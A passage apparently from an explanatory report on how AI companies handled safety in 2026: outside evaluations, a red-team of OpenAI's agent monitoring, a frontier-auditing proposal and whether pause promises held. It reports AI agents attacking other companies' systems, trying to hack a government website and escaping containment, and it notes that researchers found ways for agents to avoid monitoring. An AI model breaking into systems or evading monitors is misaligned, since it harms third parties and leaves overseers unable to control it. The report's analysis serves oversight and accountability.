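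The warning, which Wang posted under his own name, seems to be his own view. Meta's policy is still the one in Zuckerberg's August essay, which limits self-improvement but doesn't rule it out. Zuckerberg had also rejected the coordinated slowdown that Amodei and Altman wanted. Wang goes further than the essay by insisting that this path is "not inevitable", but his statement doesn't commit Meta to do anything differently.

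When critics responded, Wang defended Meta's record by pointing out that the company had delayed its Muse model for months. Faisal attributes the delay to safety concerns. Press reports in the spring blamed disappointing test results for the delay of a model code-named Avocado, which may be the one Wang meant. Both reasons could have contributed, but a company whose model is late anyway has an incentive to cite safety.

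### Who could check

Outsiders learned important facts in 2026 that the companies had not published. METR's investigation, which required OpenAI's permission, showed how many agents took part in the Hugging Face attack. Transluce, another evaluator, found that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a US Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this when Condon reported it. Transluce's finding was useful partly because it did not come from the company.

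METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes an outside test in which two researchers with deep access spent three weeks looking for gaps in OpenAI's monitoring as it stood in July. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that reinforcement learning runs were not monitored when the testing began. Outside access revealed this last gap, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement in August that it had focused its monitoring partly on such runs, unless the report and the statement describe different runs or dates.

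Six months before the break-in, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed making such checks routine. Auditors would verify a company's safety claims and compare its practices with the law, industry standards and its own policies. They would look at the whole company, including models that only its staff use, because a model can do harm without going on sale, as in July's accident.

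The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the first, the best current practice, auditors mostly examine one system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach soon, auditors get more private information and cover the company's risks more broadly. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. The third and fourth levels are not yet technically possible.

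An auditor at the second level might well have asked which of OpenAI's tests ran without monitoring, and so found the gap before the agents did. Auditors would also see how a company divides its computing power, so they could check whether a pause had slowed research or only moved it to other models, and whether Anthropic had really planned to start pretraining in November.

Under the proposal, audit findings would lapse when the facts behind them changed, and a serious incident would trigger a new review. Because a company that pays its auditors can choose lenient ones, auditors would have to disclose their financial ties, and a nonprofit body with government-approved standards could remove bad auditors. Several of the proposal's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which might win more work if companies adopted it. Auditors would still be better placed than readers of a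 company blog to notice what the company had left out.

An audit can't make anyone stop, however, unless a board, regulator or court acts on it. California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, and the lawsuit may force the company to produce documents that a voluntary evaluator couldn't demand.

### Did the promises work?

Safety practice arguably held up under pressure. OpenAI restricted Astra because of a warning sign, not an accident involving that model. It caught the September escape quickly, discarded a training run and accepted permanent overhead for monitoring. Anthropic delayed its next model although, by its own account, nothing had gone wrong.

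The case against the companies' response is that OpenAI monitored its agents properly only after they had attacked another company, and isolated them properly only after a second escape. Its two training pauses lasted less than four weeks in total. It launched Astra between the pauses and had Astra's successor ready by November. Anthropic's decision had no immediate trigger, but it followed a summer in which its models had broken into other companies' systems.

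The harsher reading better fits the order of events at OpenAI. It is too early to say which reading fits Anthropic, because that depends on whether it extends the delay if its safeguards aren't ready by the January deadline. Both companies acted differently from what their written promises suggested. In February, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, but it later delayed a model anyway. OpenAI still promised to halt at the Critical level, yet it put a Critical model on sale within weeks.

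The companies stopped some work when incidents and security fears arose. The work they continued was mainly research, and the pursuit of superintelligence may help explain why. OpenAI's research agents, for example, ran for much longer per researcher in October than in mid-August, despite the September pause.
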